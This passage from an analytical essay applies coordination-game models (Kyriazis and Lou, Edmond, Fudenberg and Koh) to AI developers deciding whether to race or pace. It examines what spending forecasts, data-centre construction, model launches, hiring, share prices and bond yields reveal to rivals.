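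For instance, with two followers and noise of 0.1, followers with signals below about 0.25 may race even after the leader slows. A leader that knows $v$ is 0.2 then expects to lose about 0.48 by slowing, although a joint slowdown would give every developer 0.2. The leader may therefore keep racing at any $v$ up to about 0.30.

The draft extends the uniqueness result to a leader with only noisy evidence, but the outcome is then no longer fully efficient. The leader might have slowed by mistake, so followers can no longer rule out the bad cases.

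### Followers who expect exaggeration

A rate rise and a decision to slow are at least there for all to see. Developers can also act where nobody is looking, so as to change what rivals think they see. Chris Edmond models this in a paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2013. In the working paper, Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, considers a regime of strength $\theta$ that falls if the share of citizens acting against it exceeds $\theta$. The regime secretly adds some amount $a$ to its apparent strength, at a cost. Each citizen sees

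$$x_i=\theta+a+\text{private error}$$

and knows that the regime has every reason to exaggerate.

Exaggeration helps the regime because citizens don't know how much to subtract. If exaggeration costs the regime one unit per unit added, acting against the regime has an effective cost of 0.4, and private noise is 0.1, then all regimes with strengths between 0.30 and 0.55 exaggerate to exactly 0.55. A regime at 0.30 adds 0.25 and one at 0.50 adds 0.05, so their citizens get the same distribution of signals. Only regimes below 0.30 fall, whereas every regime below 0.60 would fall without manipulation.

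More accurate private signals make this worse. When their noise is 0.01, the regime survives at any strength above about 0.05. Citizens' signals then cluster close to their average, so a small shift in the average moves nearly all of them across the cutoff. When noise is above about 0.40, the regime is no better off exaggerating in this example, and the minimum strength it needs to survive returns to 0.60.

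When each further bit of exaggeration is harder than the last, stronger regimes always look stronger, so citizens acting as a single opponent with precise evidence could still infer a regime's true strength from its apparent strength. Separate citizens, however, receive different signals, so they make different guesses about the exaggeration, and each must also guess how the others will interpret it.

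With that kind of cost, manipulation causes more regimes to fall when citizens know very little, and a regime would gain if it could credibly promise not to exaggerate.

Edmond also distinguishes how much information people get from how easily the regime can manipulate it. In the version with constant costs, making manipulation 1 per cent more expensive has twice the effect of making signals 1 per cent more precise, and always in the opposite direction. So when private evidence is already good, more reports of a leading developer's claims could help it mislead its rivals, whereas an auditor that made false claims more expensive would make misleading them harder.

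Suspicion can also force an honest leader to act more drastically. In *Radicalism in Mass Movements* (Chen and Suen 2019), citizens judge how bad things are from the reforms that opposition leaders demand, and they know that leaders like to exaggerate. The leader therefore has to demand more radical reform to stay credible, although this lowers the chance of success. Similarly, a developer with a reputation for alarm might have to halt training for six months to convey the same level of concern that a more trusted rival could convey by halting for six weeks.

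### Do the leader's interests explain the difference?

The central bank and its speculators want opposite things over a range of $\theta$, while Kyriazis and Lou's leader and followers want the same thing. But the models don't support a simple rule that a visible leader creates many equilibria if its interests are opposed to the followers' and one if they are aligned.

| Model | Leader's interests | What followers learn from | Outcome |
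|---|---|---|---|
| Angeletos and colleagues | Opposed | A visible, costly move and private signals | A continuum of equilibria |
| The same, with one large opponent | Opposed | The same | One as noise vanishes |
| Kyriazis and Lou, noisy followers | Aligned | A visible, final move and private signals | One, and efficient |
| Kyriazis and Lou, precise followers | Aligned | The same | More than one possible, some inefficient |
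| Edmond | Opposed | Strength and exaggeration mixed in one signal | One |

There can be several outcomes even when interests are aligned, and only one when they are opposed. Interests are opposed both between Edmond's regime and its citizens and between the central bank and speculators, but only the central bank model has several outcomes. Edmond attributes this difference to what people observe: his citizens see only the sum of the regime's strength and its exaggeration, whereas speculators see the bank's move and have separate evidence about the bank's strength. Speculators can therefore agree on how to interpret the move, which Edmond's citizens cannot do because they don't observe a separate move.

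What a move reveals depends partly on the mover's interests. A leader that wants what its followers want slows when slowing is worthwhile, so its example lets them rule out the cases where it isn't. A bank defending itself acts only when its position is neither hopeless nor safe, and observers can read its move as a sign of strength or of worry. A leader that shares its followers' interests therefore starts with an advantage, but keeps it only while followers learn more from its example than they stand to lose by misjudging one another.

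None of these papers changes the leader's interests while holding everything else fixed. For example, Kyriazis and Lou's leader also adds to the participation that followers care about, whereas the central bank is not part of the crowd. A clean test would need a single game in which changing the leader's share of the benefit could move its interests from aligned with the followers' to opposed.

### A leading developer that slows, or buys

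A leading developer that slows fits Kyriazis and Lou's model. Rivals can see what it does, or at least what it releases, and its slowing counts towards the number of developers needed. It may also know more than its rivals because it tests the most capable models first. Kyriazis and Lou argue that visibility alone can make a player a leader, even if no one has put it in charge.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly, though. The leader in the model cannot reverse its choice, but a real developer could end a training pause. The model also leaves out free riding, the bonus $g$ that a developer could earn in the original game by racing while others slowed. A racer in the model therefore gains nothing when the leader slows, whereas a real rival could take the leader's customers and staff.

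It is harder to say how much followers know. A rival close to the frontier runs its own tests and may know nearly as much as the leader, so it might not follow. A developer two years behind has less evidence of its own and would be easier to lead, but its participation probably matters less. This isn't a reason for a leader to hide its safety results, and Kyriazis and Lou caution against reading their result as a case for keeping followers uninformed, since a leader may also need to learn from them. But sharing evidence would not guarantee slowing, because with two followers and a $v$ that everyone knows to be between 0 and 0.5, slowing and racing are both equilibria.

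Rivals may also be unsure why a developer slowed. In the model, followers know that the leader slows only if joint slowing is worthwhile. A real developer might slow because a training run failed or chips arrived late, or because it hopes rivals will stop too while it is ahead. Each possibility makes slowing weaker evidence of danger, just as the one-in-three chance of acting for effect does.

A developer that announces a large compute purchase is in a position closer to the central bank's if it wants rivals to stop trying to catch up. Rivals might treat a purchase above a certain size as proof that they can't catch up, or they might ignore it, and either reading could sustain itself. The number of rivals also matters. If only one could realistically challenge the buyer, it would not have to guess what other challengers would do, and the purchase would be much less able to create several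 equilibria.

But unlike a painful interest rate, chips are useful to whoever buys them. The strongest developer may well buy the most for ordinary commercial reasons, so a big order doesn't necessarily come from a middling firm that feels threatened. The announced purchases that matter most for signalling are those the developer would not have made if nobody had been watching, and rivals can't observe these separately. They see one headline figure that mixes firm orders with options and hopes, much as Edmond's citizens see strength and exaggeration in a single signal.

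## What compute purchases, model releases and hiring tell rivals

Nobody publishes a count of the AI developers that are slowing down. Rivals instead see one another buying chips, launching models and recruiting staff. The models so far suggest five questions to ask about each of these actions:

1. Who sees it, and when? Developers can coordinate best on something that they all see promptly and know that the others see.
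2. How noisy is it? A large shared error makes a single equilibrium more likely.
3. Can the developer undo it? An early, final move reveals the evidence behind it, while a position that can still change also depends on what developers expect of one another.
4. Does it reveal evidence about $\theta$ (how hard a slowdown is), or does it reveal the action itself, meaning whether the developer is racing or slowing?
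5. What else could explain it?

The same questions apply to share prices and bond yields, which move when investors react to AI news.

### Spending forecasts and orders

Large technology companies report their capital spending every quarter and forecast it for the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the 2026 forecasts of four of the biggest spenders, in billions of dollars:

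| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

Every developer can see these figures as soon as they come out and knows that its rivals can too. The figures are also a good guide to how much companies are spending. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. In its third-quarter results for 2025, Alphabet forecast spending of $91 billion to $93 billion for that year, less than half of its forecast for 2026.

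The figures are much weaker evidence that a company is racing. Alphabet attributed its 2025 forecast to growth across its business and demand from cloud customers, and a company could have both without training a more capable model. Amazon's spending also covers its retail business. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. Some spending may not appear in the totals. Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion, and will pay to lease the buildings once they open. Fitzgerald wasn't sure whether even Meta's fifth would count towards its reported capital spending.

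A cut to a spending forecast is no easier to interpret. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October 2026 and blamed other companies for delivering capacity late. It could have given the same explanation if it had privately decided to train fewer models. Love and Soper (2026), however, wrote in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* that Microsoft had maintained its guidance.

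The forecasts are also a weak guide to a company's most recent decisions. By October the four companies had already spent over $515 billion of the year's total, so a forecast that barely moved after Amodei's call for pacing in September is poor evidence that nobody wanted to slow. Long-term orders reflect even older decisions. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. It had signed multiyear agreements for computing capacity, inventory and energy, and the total doesn't show which models it will train with them, or when.

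Chip makers' results show the same demand. NVIDIA, whose chips several leading AI developers use, reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that $60.1 billion of this came from hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and the rest from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses.

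Nvidia's data-centre revenue doesn't show who bought the chips, so a drop in one company's purchases can easily go unnoticed. Revenue grew by 21 per cent in one quarter. If a customer responsible for 5 per cent of that quarter's sales had bought nothing, revenue would still have grown by about 15 per cent. The figure also excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so a developer that switched to those could appear to be slowing down.

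Nvidia's own orders are even less direct evidence of what developers are doing now, because they reflect how much Nvidia expects to sell, which depends on its forecast of what developers will want. Its supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, but Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory. Only $69 billion of the total is due by the end of January 2027, and another $203 billion is due in the following fiscal year.

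Spending on this scale does show that companies expect a great deal from AI. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026, and risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. The paper uses this investment to estimate how large a productivity boom would justify it.

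In the slowdown game, rivals learn more from such a belief about $c$, the cost of slowing, than about $\theta$. A company that depends on AI revenue for its future would lose more by slowing, and its rivals can see that. Large purchases can therefore make a slowdown look less likely even if they reveal nothing about the danger of the next model.

### Construction and use

Large data centres are difficult to hide while they are being built. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the non-profit research institute finds them using satellite images, building permits and company statements. The institute examines the cooling equipment outside, sometimes counting the fans, to estimate how much power the computers can draw, and then infers how many chips the site could hold.

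The estimates are good but rough. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. With an error of that size, rivals could miss a decision to install a fifth fewer chips. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

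Anyone can look up these estimates, but other satellite evidence is for sale. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own model of data-centre activity. A developer that buys it learns more about its rivals but may not know which of them have also bought it, so the model is closer to a private signal than a public one.

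Data centres are also slow to build. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that they take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from groundbreaking to operation. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. A data centre that opens today may therefore reflect what its owner believed two or three years ago.

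Even a perfect map of data centres would not show what companies use them for. Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes that companies may use the same site to run experiments, train models or serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from cloud companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangements for a given site are often secret. Drones with thermal cameras can help show that a site is running, but training models and serving customers both produce heat.

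Suppose a developer uses 40 per cent of its chips for research and training and 60 per cent to serve customers. It then halves its research and training, which frees up 20 per cent of its chips. If customer demand grows by a third, the developer needs all the freed chips to meet it. The developer has slowed sharply, but its data centres are as busy as before and it has no reason to cancel an order.

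Epoch AI's account includes one visible pause. Microsoft stopped work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025, and satellite images showed the idle site. Epoch AI concluded that the project would probably take longer than planned. The images could not show whether anyone was training fewer models, and such a delay would affect training only later, if at all.

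Compute purchases are hard to undo. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data centre at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years and its data centres seven to 40. But the owner can switch chips between training and serving customers without building anything, and rivals can see the purchase but not how the developer uses the chips.

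Compute purchases are therefore most like the earlier example of last year's compute orders, where the equilibrium stayed unique because better private evidence could not remove the outside noise. Here the noise comes from construction delays and customer demand, which developers don't reduce by learning more about safety. A contract to rent compute for a training run next month would reflect current activity much more closely, but rivals seldom see such contracts.

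### Model releases

A model release is a much more immediate signal. Rivals can usually try a new model as soon as it comes out, and they know that everyone else can too. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) lists the major releases of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version has 16 release dates in 2025 alone, or about one every three weeks.

Some outsiders see a model before its release. The evaluation organisation METR got access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before release, and the US and UK AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. But the developer may have had the model for months by then. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release in March 2023.

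That example is old, and the delay varies by model, but there is still a gap between internal and released capability. A launch shows what a developer had finished and was willing to offer, so rivals must guess what it has trained since. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a longer delay of this kind makes pacing harder to sustain.

A model launch is ambiguous evidence of racing because it doesn't show whether the developer is still training. A developer that stopped training in March could still launch a model in June that it had finished in February. A lack of launches is ambiguous too, since a developer may be training at full speed without releasing anything.

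A gap between major launches is stronger evidence of a pause when the developer usually launches often. Andrews and Farboodi's list includes three major launches by Google in 2025 and six by OpenAI. If launches came at random at those rates, Google would go four months without one 37 per cent of the time even if it had not paused, and OpenAI 14 per cent of the time. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a developer has paused, and then sees no major launch from it for four months. If a paused developer launches nothing, the rival should raise its estimate to about 23 per cent for Google and 45 per cent for OpenAI.

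These figures overstate how much a lack of releases reveals about a pause, since a paused developer may still have finished models to launch. The launches in the list are also irregular. Google went nearly eight months without one in 2025, between Gemini 2.5 in March and Gemini 3 Pro in November.

Launch dates can also reflect marketing. In November 2025, xAI launched Grok 4.1 on the 17th and Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on the 18th. Either company could have moved its date in response to the other, but neither could have built a model overnight. A cluster of launches is therefore weak evidence that anyone has sped up development.

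#### What developers publish about their models

Many developers release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's capabilities and the results of safety tests. A card can give rivals some of the developer's own evidence. If it reports that tests found a dangerous ability, every developer learns this at once and knows that the others have too. The card can also show how long the developer held the model back. But the developer writes the card and chooses most of what goes in, so rivals have to allow for selective reporting, as citizens must allow for exaggeration in Edmond's model.

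Benchmark scores make models easier to compare because developers report results on the same sets of problems. A score shows how capable a model was when it was tested, but not how fast its developer is progressing now. Developers also choose which scores to advertise and can train models with popular benchmarks in mind.

New models don't always suggest that progress is speeding up. Andrews and Farboodi checked how forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, changed around 30 model release dates. The median forecast date for the arrival of "general artificial intelligence" moved earlier around 17 of them and later around the other 13. A disappointing launch could make a slowdown look easier, because it suggests that a rival is further behind than others had feared. Other news also affected the forecasts, so the launches may not have caused all of these changes.

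When a developer announces a model but withholds it, rivals learn that the capability exists but can't test it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse. It released that version in November and introduced the much larger GPT-3 the following year. OpenAI had continued to build better models while limiting access to GPT-2, so anyone who took the delay as the start of a slowdown would have been wrong. If a developer withholds a model without announcing it, rivals learn nothing unless someone leaks the news.

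A developer can shut off access to a released model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In either case, rivals still know that someone has built a model with those capabilities.

### Hiring

Rivals get only partial information about job offers, often from people with a stake in the story. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who left OpenAI for Meta, denied that he and his colleagues had received such bonuses. Both men had a stake, and rivals had no contracts against which to check their claims.

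Even an accurate figure for a pay offer would reveal little about a company's intent. A high offer shows that the company badly wants a researcher. It may be racing, but it may also have fallen behind, want to keep the researcher away from a competitor, or want someone to work on safety. The same researcher could help the company speed up or slow down, and the company can change the assignment after the researcher arrives.

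Official staff counts are more reliable but very broad. ynet, in *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, reported that Google's workforce had grown by 7.7 per cent to about 204,760 people in the third quarter of 2026, when its capital spending was 114 per cent higher than a year earlier. Microsoft was cutting 4,800 jobs and offering voluntary retirement to as many as 60,000 employees, although its capital spending had risen by about 30 per cent. An observer who looked only at staff numbers might conclude that Google was racing and Microsoft was slowing, even though capital spending was rising at both.

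A few dozen researchers may matter more to a company's AI models than thousands of other employees, and total headcount doesn't show where those researchers work. Job postings are more specific, but they cost almost nothing to publish. A company may advertise jobs it never fills, leave old postings online or recruit its most important researchers privately.

Recruitment also gives rivals mostly private information. A job candidate may mention that a competitor's training run went badly, but only the interviewer hears it. A researcher who changes companies may help the new employer understand how hard a slowdown would be, but this knowledge, like the private observations in Dasgupta's model, doesn't give the whole industry anything to coordinate on.

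### Share prices

Share prices are highly public signals, but investors don't always react promptly. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that approached the best American ones on reasoning tasks, apparently at a much lower cost. A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, as many investors concluded that AI developers would need fewer of its chips.

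For a developer wondering about a slowdown, the same news meant nearly the opposite. If more companies could reach the frontier cheaply, more of them would have to join for a slowdown to hold, so $\theta$ would be higher. In Angeletos and Werning's market for an asset whose payoff depends on the slowdown, a high price goes with racing. Here, chip shares fell on news that made racing harder to stop, so a developer that took the fall as a sign of restraint would have been wrong.

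Share prices also respond to many things other than AI developers' plans. On 29 October 2026, a record fall in Alphabet's shares erased nearly $500 billion of market value. Love and Soper link the fall to slower growth in advertising and to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left five days before the company's November results, which gave investors another reason to reconsider its shares.

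Still, a falling share price could affect a race without revealing what rivals are doing. If investors punish companies for spending heavily on AI, racing becomes more expensive relative to slowing. The share price then changes developers' payoffs, as the interest rate did in the models of currency crises. Investors' reactions in October were mixed, though. Microsoft had spent less than analysts expected, and its shares rose at first but lost those gains within a day.

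### Bond yields

Andrews and Farboodi looked to bond yields for news about AI because a technology that transformed the whole economy should change interest rates. If people expect to be much richer later, or think AI might kill everyone, they have less reason to save now, so rates should rise. Greater uncertainty about the future could push rates down.

Andrews and Farboodi tracked daily changes in US government bond yields from 30 trading days before to 30 trading days after each of the 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Where these periods overlapped, they used a regression that allowed several releases to affect yields on the same day. They then compared the results with those from 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real set.

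Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and the decline lasted about six weeks after a release. It typically began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, which doesn't surprise Andrews and Farboodi because some outsiders had early access. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side, a movement as large as the one observed had about a 4 per cent probability of occurring by chance, after they corrected for testing many kinds of bond. Over the full 30 days, the probability was about 13 per cent. A second test, which shifted the yields in time instead of drawing new release dates, gave probabilities of 8 and 15 per cent.

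The pattern was clearer around the releases that moved Metaculus forecasts to earlier dates. The corrected probability from the random dates was below 1 per cent over the shorter window and was 4 per cent over the longer one. Yields did not change significantly around the other releases. The first version of the study, which MIT Sloan described, covered only 15 release dates. The average decline appeared again in a sample twice as large, which is reassuring.

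It is much less clear what investors learned. In the simplest economic model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower consumption growth, or that they see less chance of an extreme outcome such as an existential disaster or a world without scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss other explanations. For example, AI might shift wealth towards rich households that save more of it, or it might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

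Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of a model with published weights but fell around closed releases. Across both kinds of release, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

A developer could hardly detect the effect of a single launch on bond yields. If yields typically move by 0.05 percentage points a day and each day's move is independent of the last, they would drift by about 0.39 percentage points over 60 trading days through chance alone, nearly four times the average effect of a release. Researchers can detect such an effect by averaging over many launches, but rivals have to respond to one launch at a time.

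Chip shares did not provide a reliable alternative either. Andrews and Farboodi found no systematic movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500 around the releases, apart from brief periods early in the window. AI news can still move chip shares, as their large fall after DeepSeek's release shows.

### Which signals developers could coordinate on

Model launches and spending forecasts are the two ordinary business signals that nearly everyone sees and knows that others see. Launches are more timely, and several in a row could convince each developer that the others are racing. Spending forecasts come out only every three months and mostly reflect older decisions, but they make it widely known that large companies are preparing for more AI. Neither is a good way to coordinate a slowdown, because a developer that slows may keep launching finished models and taking delivery of chips.

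A pause is harder to see than a compute purchase, which produces filings, permits and buildings. An unannounced pause may produce only a gap between launches, during which rivals would probably still count the developer as racing. Their count of racing developers becomes noisier when an unknown number have quietly paused, just as it does when an unknown number fake restraint.

If a developer announces its pause, rivals learn of it at once. An announced pause is also more like a place in Grafenhofer and Kuhle's queue than a purchase is, because the developer can call it off. But rivals can't confirm from outside that training has stopped. For the announcement to be as credible as a purchase, someone they trust would have to see how the developer was using its chips.

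| Signal | Who sees it, and when | Noise | Can the developer undo it? | What it mainly reveals | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and orders | Everyone, quarterly | Low for money, high for intent | Rarely | Past plans and the cost of slowing | Cloud demand, late deliveries |
| Construction | Anyone with satellite data, over months or years | Moderate | Partly | Future capacity | Permits, building delays |
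| Use of chips | Mostly the operator and user | High for outsiders | Yes, quickly | The action itself, if visible | Customer demand |
| Model launches | Everyone, at launch | Moderate | Not if weights are public | Past progress, some evidence about $\theta$ | Marketing, finished models |
| Hiring | A few people at first | High | Often | Little about either | Rivalry for talent, safety work |
| Market prices | Everyone, continuously | High | Does not apply | Investors' beliefs | Profits, interest rates, other news |
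| Announced pause | Everyone, at once | High without verification | Yes | The action itself, if true | Technical trouble, publicity |

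## Observing rivals in order to respond: racing and pacing over time

A developer that sees a rival pause can take the pause as evidence, perhaps that the rival's safety tests went badly or that enough others will slow. It can also respond by pausing too, and by racing again if the rival restarts. Most of the models so far concern the first use, in which a price or head count combines evidence that developers hold privately.

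Developers can respond to each other's actions even if neither has private information. Suppose two developers agree exactly on how dangerous the next model would be, and each knows that the other agrees. They might both hold back because each could start racing again if the other did, or both race because neither expects the other to stop. So even if both racing and slowing turned out to be self-fulfilling, that wouldn't by itself show that the developers' visible actions had pooled their private evidence.

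As in the original slowdown game with a known $\theta$, two outcomes can coexist when players choose only once. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds this for two states when losing control of AI would be bad enough and neither state is too far ahead. But players that choose only once can't respond to each other, so we need a model that runs over time to see what responding adds.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

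*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A firm's capability $A_i$ is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate $g$ between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold. At or below the threshold there is no risk. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a hazard rate $\lambda$ that stays the same or grows as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, firm $i$ earns

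$$\pi_i=e^{\alpha A_i-\beta A_j},\qquad \alpha>\beta>0$$

A firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but equal progress raises both firms' profits. Firms discount future profits at a rate $r$. Each firm always sees the other's capabilities and knows everything else about the game.

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed forever. The pacing strategy depends on who is ahead. Firms that are tied race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed $g$. If they start a little above it, they pause until safety catches up. If they start far above it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader's best response may be to wait for its rival immediately, to race a little further before waiting, or never to stop.

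### When racing and pacing are both equilibria

Suppose the firms are tied at the safety threshold and the hazard above it is constant. Measured in multiples of a firm's current annual profit, joint pacing and joint racing are worth

$$P=\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)},\qquad R=\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

Pacing firms grow more slowly but face no risk. For example, let $\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=0.2$, $g=0.5$ and $r=0.15$, with time in years. Joint pacing is then worth $1/(0.15-0.05)=10$, and joint racing is worth $1/(0.05+\lambda)$.

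| Hazard $\lambda$ per year | Joint pacing | Joint racing | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10 | 14.3 | Racing only |
| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Both |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, or 0.05 here. Below it, joint racing is worth more to each firm than joint pacing. A firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, so no threat can keep both firms pacing permanently.

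The upper cutoff is $(1-g)\alpha$, or 0.15. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead at the safety threshold and the rival behind it will always race. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up profit growth of $(1-g)\alpha$ a year but avoids the hazard for that time. Once the hazard exceeds 0.15, avoiding it is worth more than the lost growth, so racing forever is no longer the leader's best response, even though the rival never slows.

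Between the cutoffs, a firm is willing to slow only if its rival slows too. The width of this range, $(1-g)\beta$, is the profit growth a firm gains each year when its rival slows. At a hazard of 0.10 both firms prefer pacing, worth 10, to racing, worth 6.7. But if they are tied, one firm can't make the world safer by slowing alone, because its rival keeps advancing the frontier.

A simple threat can sustain pacing in this range. Each firm paces as long as both have always paced, and races forever once either has raced. The threat is credible because joint racing is itself an equilibrium, so neither firm would want to stop racing while the other continues. Here the firms watch each other to detect racing, and they learn nothing new about the danger from a rival's capability.

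When the hazard grows with the gap, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. Faster safety progress favors pacing. At $g=0.8$ the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06, so at a hazard of 0.10 only the pacing equilibrium would remain of the two. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the gap, the racing equilibrium can still exist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

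Pacing also has to start before firms get too far ahead of safety. At a hazard of 0.10, tied firms above the threshold would pause only if safety could catch up within about 3.2 years. Otherwise, they would keep racing.

Pacing isn't always the most profitable option for the firms, either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows that under some conditions, which this example meets at a hazard of 0.10, both firms earn more than 10 in another equilibrium that involves taking turns at risky development. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so an arrangement that suits them both can still endanger everyone else. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to others.

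### Rivals who find out late

Developers can have models that rivals don't yet know about, as OpenAI did for seven months with GPT-4. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a *deployment lag* $L$, the time before a gain in capability becomes visible and brings profits and risk. A firm that starts racing can build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival notices.

Suppose the rival paces until it sees the breach and then races forever. With a constant hazard, breaking the arrangement is worth

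$$B(L)=\int_0^L e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta g+\lambda)s}\,ds+e^{\beta(1-g)L}\int_L^\infty e^{-(r-\alpha+\beta+\lambda)s}\,ds$$

The first integral is what the firm earns while its rival is still pacing. The second is what it earns once both are racing, and the factor in front of it is the benefit of a lead that the rival never closes. A longer lag increases both advantages.

At a hazard of 0.10, the formula becomes $B(L)=20-13.3\,e^{-0.05L}$. Breaking a pacing arrangement is worth 6.7 if the rival notices at once, 7.9 if the rival notices after two years and 9.6 after five. If the rival takes more than about 5.75 years to notice, breaking the arrangement is worth more than the 10 from pacing, and the arrangement fails.

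The longest lag that pacing can survive depends heavily on the hazard. It is about one year at a hazard of 0.06, just above the lower cutoff, and about 18 years at 0.14. From 0.15 upwards, pacing can survive any lag. Prompt information therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile. None of these rates is an estimate for real firms, so we can't compare the limits with GPT-4's seven months.

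Shortening the lag doesn't remove the racing outcome. For the case with a lag, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* uses Nash equilibrium, a less demanding standard that doesn't require threats to be credible after every possible history. By that standard, joint racing is an equilibrium at every hazard and every lag. Better visibility makes a second outcome possible, but to reach it, the firms still have to expect it of each other.

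The model also assumes that an internal AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. This assumption probably makes the model too favorable to pacing. A developer that used an unreleased system to speed up its own research would benefit before rivals could see the system, which would make a secret race more tempting.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress. Such reports would help by exposing breaches, even if they revealed nothing new about the danger.

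### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which develops at full speed until it stops permanently. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race always ends by the point where a firm would no longer want to advance even if its rival stood still. A firm at that point knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and want to stop too, so neither has a reason to go on. Visibility therefore rules out an endless race in this model, whereas it left racing possible in the pacing model.

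An endless race can again be an equilibrium if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay. In their numerical example, stopping together is worth 10 times current profits, racing forever is worth 1.2 times, and stopping without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.7 times. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, although equilibria in which both firms stop also remain. The hazard in this example is so high that a race would end in disaster after one unit on average, so detection would have to be extremely slow to sustain it. The delay needed is shorter when the technology is less dangerous.

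Even with faster news, each firm would still like the other to stop first, because the one that stops second ends up slightly ahead, so both may go too far. When monitoring is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average monitoring delay.

A firm may also worry that its rival will never stop, whatever the rival sees. Firms that think this very likely all race. Two sensible firms that strongly trust each other almost never race forever. With an intermediate level of trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria.

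Faster news can make matters worse when trust is low. Suppose each firm in the example thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, both can agree to stop at the same moment. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and every equilibrium is an endless race. If it takes less than 0.6 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a sensible rival will soon follow.

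This is a reason not to assume that more monitoring always helps, but in the example it applies only when firms think the chance that their rival is willing to stop is below about 12 per cent. The leaders of rival AI companies may trust one another more than that. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

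### Knowing who is ahead

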